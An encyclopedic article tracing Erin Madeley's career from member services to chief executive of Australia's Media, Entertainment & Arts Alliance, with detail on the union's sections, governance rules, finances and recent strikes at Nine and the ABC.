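# Erin Madeley: career path to chief executive of the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance

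## The union and the post of chief executive

Erin Madeley is an Australian trade union official who became chief executive of the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA) in July 2022. MEAA is the union for Australia's journalists, performers, crew, venue staff and musicians, and the chief executive is its most senior employee. It is unclear whether Madeley still held the post at the end of 2026. On 30 November, *DINGO*, a column in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, described Adam Portelli, Madeley's deputy since October 2022, as acting chief executive in an item on MEAA's views on artificial intelligence and copyright. The column does not mention Madeley or explain Portelli's title, so Madeley could have been on leave or have left the job.

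### Members and sections

MEAA dates from 1992, when three unions merged: the Australian Journalists Association, Actors Equity, and the Australian Theatrical and Amusement Employees Association, whose members worked backstage and in venues. Some of the old names are still in use. Performers belong to a division called Equity, and in 2025 MEAA disclosed a $2,000 loan to a benevolent fund named after the journalists' association.

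The union has four such divisions, which it calls sections. Media covers journalists and related workers. Equity covers actors, dancers, stunt performers and other performers. Entertainment, Crew & Sport (ECS) takes in technicians, screen and stage crew, and the staff of theatres and sporting venues, and the Musicians section includes orchestral players. MEAA's annual report for 2024/25, which forms part of the Fair Work Commission's *Financial Report for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025), adds some less obvious workplaces: public relations, advertising, book publishing and websites. (The Fair Work Commission is Australia's national workplace tribunal. It also registers unions and publishes their rules and returns.)

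Like other unions, MEAA negotiates enterprise agreements, the collective agreements that set pay and conditions at an employer, and supports members in disputes. In 2024 its members at the newspaper publisher Nine went on strike for five days to break a deadlock over their agreement, and won a pay rise. MEAA also does work specific to its industry, such as distributing residuals, the payments that performers earn when a production is used again. In 2024/25 it distributed about $29.5 million in residuals to Equity members.

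The union had 15,291 financial members (those whose fees are paid up) at 30 June 2025, according to the annual report. The table shows each section's share and its number of delegates on the Federal Council, the union's highest governing body. The delegate numbers were counted from the seats listed in the Fair Work Commission's *Annual return of information* (2026), which MEAA lodged in March 2026.

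| Section | Members, 30 June 2025 | Share of members | Delegate seats, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 5,488 | 36% | 16 |
| Media | 4,639 | 30% | 19 |
| ECS | 3,398 | 22% | 12 |
| Musicians | 1,766 | 12% | 4 |
| Total | 15,291 | 100% | 51 |

No section has a majority, so whoever administers the union works for four groups with different employers and different ways of earning a living. Delegate numbers are not closely proportional to membership. Media has more delegates than Equity but fewer members, and it has one delegate for roughly every 244 members, compared with one for every 442 musicians. The return does not include the formula for allocating delegates.

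The return gives a later total of 15,489 members at 31 December 2025. That is 198 more than in June, a rise of 1.3 per cent, but the two counts may not be comparable because the annual report counts financial members, while the return refers only to "members".

### Whom the members elect

According to *Building best practice governance*, an undated page on MEAA's website, members elect representatives for sections, which are based on occupation, and branches, which are based on place, and elect federal officers nationally.

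A stage technician in Melbourne, for example, belongs to both the ECS section and the Victoria branch. In March 2026, Caitlyn Bryan was the ECS branch president in Victoria and Fiona Donovan was the section's Federal President. MEAA's list of the ECS committee that members elected in February 2024 includes the section's federal president and vice-presidents, as well as its presidents and vice-presidents from New South Wales and Victoria.

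Three national institutions sit above the union's sections. The Federal Council decides the union's rules and long-term plans. In August 2024, for instance, it met to hear a new four-year strategy. The Board runs the union between Council meetings and appoints the chief executive. In the 2026 return, five Board members represent branches: one each for New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia, and one for the other branches together. The Federal President, who chairs both the Council and the Board, is also an elected member. Michael Balk, a performer, became Federal President in early 2024. He presides over the whole union, though each of the four sections also has its own Federal President.

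MEAA's governance page lists a two-year term for federal councillors, but this may be out of date. Members elected the ECS committee in February 2024, so the next vote would be due in early 2026. Yet according to the March 2026 return, the rules require no election that year. Either the union held another election in 2025 or the terms are now longer.

Some MEAA branches have many more elected officers than others. The union has seven branches, one for each state and one for the Australian Capital Territory, and the South Australian branch also covers the Northern Territory. In March 2026, all four sections in New South Wales had a president and a vice-president. South Australia had four section presidents, but every delegate's seat on its branch council was vacant. Tasmania had one officer, a journalist, and three vacant vice-presidencies. Tasmania and the ACT have no separate branch addresses;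 the return lists Tasmania at the Melbourne office and the ACT at the union's headquarters in Redfern, Sydney.

Paid staff are also organised by section and by state. According to its staff page, MEAA has a director for each section and regional directors for the states, and one person may hold both kinds of job. Michelle Rae was director of Equity and of Queensland, and acting director of Media. Portelli was deputy and also ran Victoria and Tasmania. The organisers, who rank below the directors, recruit members and help them act together at work. In the smaller states an organiser may have to cover several sections. Aaron Connor, for example, is listed as the South Australian organiser for Equity, ECS and Media.

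### From elected secretaries to appointed staff

Before the union changed its system, some of its senior salaried employees were also elected officers. A federal secretary headed the national office, and branch secretaries did the equivalent job in the states.

In 2014 the Federal Council adopted the final stages of a reform that replaced the election of the federal secretary and branch secretaries with what MEAA calls "merit selection of senior staff". The chief executive succeeded the federal secretary, and regional directors succeeded the branch secretaries. Secretaries could finish their terms, and the remaining elected secretary posts lapsed at the 2014–2015 elections, or earlier if the holder left. The reform also merged the Federal Executive and the Federal Management Committee into the present Board, so the chief executive answers to a single elected body, which also sets the chief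 executive's salary.

The union presents the change from elected secretaries to a chief executive hired by the board as part of maintaining "best practice union governance", alongside audits, credit-card controls and reviews of outside contracts. It does not explain what was wrong with electing secretaries. One could argue that winning votes is a poor guide to whether a person can manage staff and budgets. A board that hires its chief executive can also look outside the union for candidates, and can replace a chief executive who performs badly without waiting for an election.

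Members lost direct control over who leads the union when an appointed chief executive replaced the elected federal secretary. They could once vote for a different secretary, but now they have to persuade the Board to make a change or elect a different Board. The change probably went further in the states. Elected branch secretaries had some independence from the national office, whereas the chief executive now sets the regional directors' salaries through performance reviews. This makes the staff more unified but also moves influence towards the centre. Whether the change was a good one depends largely on how closely the elected Board supervises the chief executive, and the vacancies in the smaller branches suggest that MEAA cannot count on a steady supply of active members.

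After the Council's decision, the rules still gave powers to the federal secretary, a post that no longer existed. On 27 February 2016 the Council approved a set of rule changes, which the union then sent to the Fair Work Commission and summarised in a notice to members (MEAA, 2016). The chief executive was to exercise the old secretary's powers "generally, but not entirely", mainly under Rule 50. Several other duties were to pass to the Federal President and, in some cases, to the Board, which could also delegate certain powers of its own to the chief executive. Regional directors were to take over the branch secretaries' administrative powers.

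The alterations also deleted the phrase "full-time officers" wherever it occurred, which shows how thoroughly the union meant to remove the older kind of official. They added definitions of "Chief Executive", "Regional Director" and "Senior Employee". The four deputy federal presidents became section federal presidents, their correct title according to the notice. A separate item created a class of associate members.

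The notice records the union's request, not the Commission's decision, but later documents fit the new arrangement. Balk, the elected Federal President, took formal responsibility for the accounts MEAA lodged in November 2025 by signing their certificate. The regulations allow either a union's secretary or another authorised officer to sign. A month later the Commission found an error in how the accounts treated the $2,000 loan to the journalists' fund, and the deputy chief executive, a member of staff, explained it.

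### A post outside the list of offices

The March 2026 return is the clearest evidence that the chief executive does not now hold an office in the union. A union must give the Fair Work Commission the name and occupation of everyone who holds an office in it. MEAA's ten-page list covers offices from the Federal President to the branch officers, including twelve for stunt workers, but it does not include Madeley. It also omits Portelli and Rae, who ran regions for the union. Everyone on it is listed as a journalist, performer, technician or musician.

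Unlike the Federal President, the chief executive is chosen by the Board and does not have to win an election. Experience for the job can come from working on the union's staff or elsewhere. Portelli had been an employment lawyer and an industrial officer at another union before joining in late 2020 as director of Media, and became deputy chief executive less than two years later. Paul Davies, the director of the Musicians section, came from another union, Professionals Australia. Kelly Wood worked with ECS members at MEAA from 2013 and became director of the section in 2019.

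An internal candidate for chief executive may therefore have to compete with experienced officials from other organisations, and cannot rely on support among the members. Madeley faced such a contest in 2022. According to MEAA (2022), the recruitment process attracted many candidates, and the Board endorsed Madeley unanimously.

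## From acting graduate to chief executive, 2005 to 2022

Erin Madeley has no documented union job outside MEAA, unlike several of her senior colleagues. She joined as an acting graduate, went to work in the member services team, and then became an organiser, a section director, director of operations and finally chief executive. Accounts give broadly the same order for her jobs but different dates for when she joined, and some of the later dates are vague.

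### Joining the union

MEAA announced on 15 June 2022 that Madeley would be its next chief executive, and said she had become a member in 2005 (MEAA, 2022). Its staff page gives the same year. Three trade publications gave 2007 in their coverage of the announcement: Mediaweek (*MEAA announces Erin Madeley as successor to chief executive Paul Murphy*, 2022), Mumbrella (*Erin Madeley to replace Paul Murphy as chief executive of MEAA*) and IF Magazine.

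The three reports should probably count as one source. They share quotations and much of their wording, so they almost certainly come from the same press release. Three outlets are unlikely to have made the same copying error, which suggests that the release originally said 2007 and that MEAA later changed the version on its website.

The union's 2016/17 annual report may explain the confusion. It is included in *financial report for year ending 30 June 2017* (2017) by Stephen Kellett of the Registered Organisations Commission, which checked unions' financial reports at the time. The union wrote that Madeley had been "with MEAA since 2007" in a note on staff changes, so the phrase most likely refers to employment. She could have become a member in 2005 and an employee two years later, and whoever drafted the 2022 release could have mixed up the two dates.

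This would fit all the evidence, but it is still a guess. The staff page says only that Madeley "joined MEAA" in 2005, which could mean either thing. MEAA's page on ECS is clearer about Kelly Wood, who later succeeded Madeley as the section's director. It says that Wood has worked for the union since 2006. None of these accounts names Madeley's drama school or mentions any acting work, so it is unclear what she did between graduating and taking a job at the union.

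### Member services and organising

Madeley's first job at MEAA was in member services. The union now has a phone and email service, Member Central, where information officers answer questions about employment conditions and membership status or refer people to their local union representative. The staff page lists a manager and five consultants. The service may have worked differently when Madeley was there, but anyone answering these enquiries would have learned a good deal about members' problems at work.

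In MEAA's 2017/18 annual report, part of the Registered Organisations Commission's *Financial Report for the year ended 30 June 2018* (2018), Federal President Simon Collins wrote that the union recruited or reactivated more than 4,000 members a year and lost more than 4,000. It had 14,670 members at the time, so it had to replace over a quarter of them every year to stay the same size.

Much of that recruitment falls to organisers, and Madeley became one after leaving member services. An undated MEAA advertisement for an organiser in Sydney describes a team that builds leaders and works with performers, journalists, musicians and crew. On film and television sets, organisers aim to get more than half of the crew into the union, and they reward crews that reach this target with a cake. In 2017/18, backstage workers at the Marriner Group's theatres raised their union membership to 50 per cent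 to strengthen their position in negotiating a new agreement.

By 2016 Madeley was lead organiser for ECS, the section for crew and venue staff, though it is unclear when she was promoted. The title suggests that she supervised other organisers, but neither the staff page nor the annual report describes her duties. The union's announcement includes this role, while IF Magazine omits it between her work in member services and her time as section director.

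The section's main screen campaign that year was Get Real on Rates, which sought an industry agreement with pay that kept up with the cost of living. On 26 October 2016, crew on 11 productions wore union T-shirts and stopped to pass a resolution calling on their employers to support the campaign. A month earlier, members at the Sydney Opera House had voted for an agreement with pay rises of 2.5 per cent. Madeley was lead organiser until late 2016, so she may well have worked on both, but the annual report that Kellett filed does not link her to either.

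### Director of Entertainment, Crew & Sport

Madeley began a break from work in late 2016. Early in 2017, during that break, MEAA appointed her director of ECS to succeed Mal Tulloch. She started in July according to the staff page, or in August according to the annual report.

The 2016/17 annual report puts Madeley's name and title above its ECS pages, but it covers the year to 30 June 2017, before she began the job, so that year's disputes can't be credited to her as director. Crew on the film *Pacific Rim: Uprising* twice voted "no" by large margins, and the labour hire firm Adecco had to back-pay more than a dozen workers at the Australian Grand Prix who had been wrongly classified as volunteers.

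According to MEAA's *Director, Entertainment, Crew and Sport Position Description*, the director plans the section's campaigns and recruitment, supervises its staff, coordinates bargaining with employers, and represents the union before tribunals such as the Fair Work Commission. The director also deals with governments and reports to the chief executive. MEAA's performance measures include growth in membership, the number of activists, and improvements in pay and conditions. It also wanted staff retention to "stabilise and improve", which suggests that the section had been losing staff.

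The document is undated, but its file name contains a number that, read as a computer time stamp, corresponds to 6 March 2019, around the end of Madeley's time in the post. The text could be older, because it includes musicians in ECS, and MEAA had moved its theatre and freelance musicians out of that section in February 2017. The union may have reused the description from the vacancy that Madeley filled.

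Bargaining must have been a large part of the job. In 2017/18 ECS had 61 of the union's 140 agreements in operation, compared with 52 for Media and 19 for Equity.

In Madeley's first year as director, the section grew by 11 per cent, from 3,031 members in June 2017 to 3,362 in June 2018, while the union as a whole shrank by about 4 per cent. Some of the rise may come from a change in how MEAA counted. The 2017 figures include 932 members in a category called "Equity/General", which is missing from the 2018 figures, and the union does not explain where those members went. If it moved some of them into ECS, the real growth was smaller. But some recruitment clearly succeeded, as crews on ten productions, including the prison drama *Wentworth*, celebrated reaching a union majority.

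The section also made progress in two long-running negotiations. In one, the Get Real on Rates campaign, the employers' body Screen Producers Australia conceded that crew pay rates had stagnated for at least ten years. It promised to propose new rates based on a production's budget, but warned it would want concessions on conditions in return.

The other negotiation was with the six major Hollywood studios. Until then the union had bargained separately over each big American film shot in Australia, and conditions varied between jobs. Crew had been asking for a standard agreement since 2013. In April 2018 the studios made an offer, and a committee of 31 senior crew members led the talks that followed. For the first time, Australian crew spoke directly with the studios' labour relations executives. On 24 June members voted overwhelmingly to accept the final offer on conditions, subject to further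 negotiation over rates and pay increases. The deal was still incomplete at the end of Madeley's first year.

Members in theatres and venues had usually campaigned one workplace at a time. The section's elected councillors decided that year to set common goals, and in April 2018 the union launched a national survey as a first step. Local bargaining continued. Crew at Opera Australia won their first real pay increase in years, and members at the Adelaide Festival Centre rejected a pay offer by three votes to two.

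It is hard to say how much of this was Madeley's work. As director she was responsible for the section's strategy and staff, but the annual report credits members and their committees and does not link her to any particular negotiation. MEAA names Kelly Wood as a staff member who worked on the Hollywood template and the rates campaign. Wood also appears in a photograph of the delegation that lobbied politicians in Canberra in October 2017 for more support for Australian film and television. The caption lists her with the chief executive, Paul Murphy, and the director of Equity, Zoe Angus, but does not list Madeley. The evidence shows only that Madeley ran the section in a year when it recruited well and its members won several agreements.

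### Director of operations

Madeley became director of operations in about 2019. According to the June 2022 announcement, she had held the post for three years, and MEAA appointed Wood to replace her at ECS in 2019. If "three years" is exact, Madeley moved in mid-2019. The possible March time stamp on the job description would fit this, since MEAA could have started looking for a new ECS director then.

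The duties of the post are less clear than the date. The ECS job description lists a director of operations among the people the section's director works with. It also lists separate directors for organising, finance, communications, technology, industrial work and education, so the director of operations presumably did not have main responsibility for any of those areas. That would leave the general running of the union, such as its offices and internal systems, but this is inferred from job titles, and MEAA may have divided the work differently by the time Madeley took over. The title still suggests that the job served the whole union, unlike her previous post at ECS.

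Madeley was director of operations during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2022, MEAA called the pandemic the largest challenge it had ever faced and credited Murphy's "calm and measured leadership" with getting the union through it (MEAA, 2022). Madeley's work in that period was probably her best preparation for running MEAA, but these three years are among the least documented of her career.

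### The appointment in 2022

Murphy had been director of Media for three years and then chief executive for seven when Madeley's appointment became public. That would mean Murphy became chief executive in 2015, though IF Magazine says 2014. Either way, Murphy took over around the time MEAA was replacing its elected secretaries with appointed staff, so Madeley may be only the second person to hold the post for any length of time under the current system. Both had already managed one of the union's sections when MEAA appointed them chief executive.

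Madeley still had to compete for the job. Collins, who chaired the Board as Federal President, said that the field included "many very impressive candidates" but that the Board had unanimously backed Madeley as the best person for the job. Collins had been Federal President since at least 2017, when Madeley became a section director, and would have had about five years to see her work, an advantage the other candidates may not have had.

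MEAA did not say who the other candidates were, how many people had applied, whether any came from outside the union, or what the Board was looking for. The Board endorsed Madeley unanimously, but the contest could have been close before then, and the Board was unlikely to publicise any disagreement when introducing a new chief executive.

When the union announced on 15 June that Madeley "will succeed" Murphy, she was still director of operations. MEAA's staff page dates her appointment to July 2022, but the Board had clearly chosen her by mid-June, so July is probably when she started the job. The exact day is unclear.

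Murphy stayed on for what the union called "a period of time" to help with the handover. Murphy had left by 17 November, when MEAA thanked the former chief executive on behalf of the members and said the union was now in Madeley's hands. By then Madeley's senior team was partly new. It included Portelli, the new deputy, and Cassie Derrick, who had moved up from deputy director to director of Media in October.

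## What the chief executive is responsible for

The chief executive manages MEAA's staff, money and bargaining with employers, but has no vote on the bodies that decide what the union should do. Rule 50 of MEAA's *Rules of the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance* (2023) describes the job in 14 clauses, the last of which lists 30 duties. Some are clerical, such as sending out minutes within 14 days of a meeting, but others are important. For example, the chief executive investigates a branch that seems badly run, and the Board can then tell the chief executive to take it over.

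These rules include changes up to 8 September 2023 and may be out of date. The Federal Council altered them again at its meeting on 30 and 31 August 2024, according to MEAA's *Federal Council rule changes lodged with the Fair Work Commission*, and that October the union asked the Commission to certify the changes. It is unclear whether they affected Rule 50 or whether the Commission approved them.

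### Powers and limits

The Board appoints the chief executive on a contract of employment and sets the pay and conditions. Rule 50 has no procedure for dismissal, which presumably depends on the contract. Members can influence the choice only by electing the Board. The latest elections, for two-year terms, were due by 17 December 2025, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Arrangement for conduct of an election* (2025), so the rules required none in 2026.

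The chief executive attends all meetings of the Federal Council and the Board but cannot vote. The chief executive may also speak, but not vote, at branch councils and section committees.

Under Rule 50, the Council and the Board control the chief executive "at all times". Between Board meetings, the chief executive can make management decisions that are consistent with what the two bodies have already decided, but must either consult the Federal President or ask the Board to ratify the decisions at its next meeting. The rules treat any use of the Rule 50 powers as being at the Board's direction unless the Board has decided otherwise, so the Board has to make a decision if it wants to restrain the chief executive.

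The Board must normally meet at least six times a year, and it met six times in 2024/25. The figures in the attendance table of the annual report that the Fair Work Commission filed in December 2025 add up to 66 attendances out of a possible 93, or about 71 per cent. Michael Balk, the Federal President, went to all six meetings, but the member for the smaller branches went to one, and Queensland's seat was empty from January 2025. Attendance is a crude measure of supervision, since members can also read papers and ring the office. Still, the Federal President was probably a more constant check on Madeley than the full Board.

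The chief executive can serve employers with logs of claims, which are lists of the union's demands, and sign industrial agreements with them. In consultation with the Federal President, the chief executive can also cancel an action by a regional director or branch council that he or she believes is against the rules or the union's policy. Both sides then have seven days to put their positions to the Board in writing, and the disputed practice stops until the Board decides.

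The chief executive employs and supervises all staff, who numbered 62 in June 2025, and must approve any pay rise. Regional directors are a partial exception, because the Board appoints them after consulting the branch.

The chief executive has more limited control over money. They keep the accounts, bank the union's income within 14 days, give the auditor the books and prepare the annual report, but can spend or lend only as the rules and the decisions of the Council and Board allow. The Board adopts the budget. In 2024/25 the union had revenue of $16.0 million and a surplus of $1.9 million, up from $1.1 million a year earlier. It also held $22.7 million in trust.

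Rule 50 also gives the chief executive editorial control of the union's publications. The 2024/25 annual report lists Madeley as its editor. Much of the evidence about the union's results under her leadership therefore comes from a document she was responsible for.

A clause in the 2023 rules lets the chief executive delegate any of these powers, except the power to delegate, to a senior employee, meaning a director. The director cannot pass a delegated power further down. MEAA (2018) explained that some people had read an earlier version of Rule 50 as restricting the chief executive's ability to delegate, and that the Federal Council had approved the new clause to settle the matter. The Fair Work Commission's *Alteration of other rules of organisation* (2019) deals with a set of changes that included Rule 50.

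### How a dispute can reach a federal court

Rule 57 covers industrial disputes, and Rule 58 covers legal proceedings on the union's behalf. Who can authorise a step depends on the step.

| Step | Who may authorise or take it |
|---|---|
| Take action in an industrial dispute | Federal Council, Board, Federal President or chief executive |
| Sign an industrial agreement | Board, Federal President or chief executive |
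| Take a dispute to a federal court or tribunal | Federal President or chief executive |
| Take a dispute to a state industrial court or commission | Federal President, chief executive or regional director |
| Sue on the union's behalf | Federal President, or a person with a sealed letter of authority |

In June 2025, MEAA took the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, to court under the Fair Work Act, the main federal workplace law. The case concerned Tom Scott, an associate producer on the children's programme *Play School*. The union alleged that the ABC had broken the Act by making staff accept one fixed-term contract after another. It wanted the court to rule on the effect of a third contract.

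Organisers and industrial officers can advise a member in this position, and a section director can recommend going to court. But under Rule 57, the Federal President or the chief executive had to decide whether to take the dispute to the Federal Court. A regional director could have authorised a case only in a state court or commission. It is debatable whether Madeley could have delegated the decision to a director, because the delegation clause refers to the powers in Rule 50 and the authority to go to court is in Rule 57.

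The Federal President is the officer who sues on the union's behalf, although someone else can do so with a letter that bears the union's seal and the signature of the Federal President or an authorised Board member. MEAA announced the proceedings in its *Media Room* on 5 June 2025 but did not say who had authorised them.

The Board is not listed among those who can send a dispute to a federal court, but it controls both of the people who are. If it had disagreed with the case, it could have told them to settle or withdraw. Rule 52 also lets the Board change or cancel administrative decisions about how the chief executive does the job. It could have acted before its next scheduled meeting, since it can meet by telephone or make decisions by email. Two section councils or three branch councils can also force it to meet within 28 days. The only body above it is the Federal Council, whose decisions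 the Board cannot overturn unless members vote to let it.

After the union filed the case, the ABC moved Scott to a permanent contract and began reviewing its fixed-term contracts. The union continued the case, which was still ongoing according to the annual report members received in November 2025. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled or the two sides have settled.

The union also supported the journalist Antoinette Lattouf, who won a separate unlawful termination claim against the ABC in June 2025.

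### The senior team and the four-year plan

Adam Portelli became Madeley's deputy in October 2022, and Cassie Derrick succeeded him as director of Media. Derrick had led the campaign for a charter of rights for freelance journalists, according to MEAA. As the person responsible for employing staff, Madeley probably made or approved both appointments, but the union did not say who chose them.

Madeley inherited most of the other directors. According to MEAA's staff page, Susan Clarkson, the director of finance, joined in 2012, and Mark Phillips, the director of communications, joined in 2015. Kelly Wood was already running ECS, and Michelle Rae had run Equity since January 2021. Madeley would have known all four from her time as director of operations. Paul Davies runs the Musicians section and is also national campaigns director.

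The rulebook has no separate rule for a deputy chief executive, so Portelli's authority as deputy must come largely from what the chief executive or the Board delegates to him. He also has powers of his own as regional director for Victoria and Tasmania. Rule 50 does not mention an acting chief executive either, the title that *DINGO* gave Portelli in November 2026, but the Board's power to appoint a chief executive presumably covers a temporary one.

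The team's main task since 2024 has been a four-year plan, which the union presented to the Federal Council that August. The plan aims for better internal organisation, a stronger industry union, and closer links with the community. In the annual report, Madeley wrote that the union had made solid progress on internal organisation in the first year. It had hired more organisers and member services staff, and introduced a new system for tracking membership. She and other executives also travelled the country with Balk to hear from delegates and members.

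The accounts support some of this. The union set aside $1 million in a new reserve for the plan, and income from membership fees and related activities rose by about 6 per cent. But staff numbers fell from 63 to 62, so the new organisers and member services staff seem to have replaced people who left or moved out of other jobs. The count includes part-timers, so the total hours worked could still have increased.

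The sections have begun to bargain together, a clearer change that the report's Equity pages link to the plan. At Opera Australia, the orchestra, singers and technical staff backed the manufacturing crew, a lower-paid and mostly female group, and won an 11.5 per cent pay rise over three years. Cast, crew and musicians on the touring musical *The Lord of the Rings* also acted together over health and safety. A chief executive is well placed to encourage this cooperation because each director runs only one section, but the report credits the members and does not describe Madeley's part.

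### Work in the four sections since July 2022

The best-known dispute in the Media section during Madeley's first years was the strike at Nine Publishing, whose papers include *The Age*. In July 2024 journalists voted for industrial action after Nine announced 90 job cuts and refused a pay rise that kept up with the cost of living. Hundreds, including some who were in Paris to cover the Olympics, walked out for five days at the start of the games, and freelancers refused to file stories. Management expressed "profound disappointment" at the timing, according to Global Voices' *Australian journalists strike for better pay and working conditions* (2024).

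Nine then offered pay rises above inflation, a clause on the ethical use of AI, reporting on diversity, and talks with freelancers. By 31 July, the date of an update in MEAA's *Latest news*, members had voted to accept the offer. Freelancers later negotiated an 11 per cent rise and a minimum of 80 cents a word. Rae, then acting director of Media, spoke for the union when the strike ended. Madeley wrote about the strike in the annual report, but it is unclear from the report whether she took part in the negotiations.

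Madeley was more visible in the ABC pay dispute of 2026, which was separate from the court case over Scott's contracts. On 23 March MEAA (2026) announced that more than 90 per cent of the nearly 1,000 staff who voted had supported industrial action. Over 2,000 then joined a 24-hour strike, according to MEAA's *ABC staff approve new agreement delivering better pay and stronger conditions*. It was the first major strike at the ABC in decades.

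The two sides reached a tentative deal by 31 March. Michael West Media's *Deal brokered to end ABC staff's pay stand-off* (2026) gives the terms as a 4 per cent rise in the first year and 3.25 per cent in each of the next two. The ABC had earlier offered 3.5 per cent in the first year and a $1,000 bonus, which it dropped from the revised offer. In MEAA's *ABC staff win better pay deal and improved conditions following successful action*, Madeley called the revised offer a significant improvement.

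Some staff gained little financially. If the later rises were the same in both offers and everyone would have received the bonus, only those earning more than about $65,000 came out ahead over the three years. However, the higher rate carries on into later years, and the deal also improved progression between pay bands. Winston (2026) reported on 6 May, in *ABC staff approve new agreement for better pay and conditions*, that staff had approved the agreement. Madeley was still speaking as chief executive when the union announced the result.

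Much of the work in Equity is slow negotiation over what performers earn and how producers treat them. During 2024/25 the union secured $2.7 million in extended licence fees and improved residuals for performers in seven Australian productions. The annual report gives two descriptions of the year's $29.5 million in residuals. One page describes it as money the union distributed, and another as money the enforcement team recovered from producers who had not paid. The first description is safer because some of the money may have been routine payments.

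Equity members were also negotiating with Screen Producers Australia. Committees of performers, including stunt delegates, worked on the talks and expected to win new clauses on diversity in casting, safety and intimate scenes. By late 2025 the two sides had not agreed on protections against AI, and the union had not yet presented its claims on pay and on residuals for Australian feature films.

ECS had its clearest success at Marvel Stadium in Melbourne, where workers approved an agreement in 2024/25, with 97 per cent of those voting in favour. It raised base pay by 18 to 30 per cent over three years, to close the gap with other venues in the city, and cut the cost of staff parking. New employees would meet union representatives when they started, which should help recruitment. Wood was on extended leave for most of that year and a deputy director ran the section, so the deputy director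 was probably responsible for the staff side of the campaign. Talks with Screen Producers Australia continued over pay for film and television crew, a problem the section was already working on when Madeley ran it.

For musicians, the main goal has been a minimum fee of $250 per performer for each publicly funded gig. Members endorsed the figure, and Davies's section has campaigned for it. In May 2025 the government agency Music Australia confirmed the union's finding that musicians rarely earn more than $6,000 a year from their music. Most state and territory governments have endorsed the fee, according to the section's Victorian president in the annual report. The union is still asking commercial operators to adopt the fee, so many gigs are not yet covered.

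Madeley's own contribution is most visible when she represents all four sections. She spoke about the dangers of AI at the congress of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national body for unions, and the congress adopted MEAA's AI policies. On 22 August 2025, after technology companies said they were willing to pay for the creative work they use to develop AI, she announced that the union would meet the Tech Council of Australia and the ACTU, according to MEAA's *Media Room*. She also sits on the Creative Communities Council, and any fees for her work there go to MEAA.
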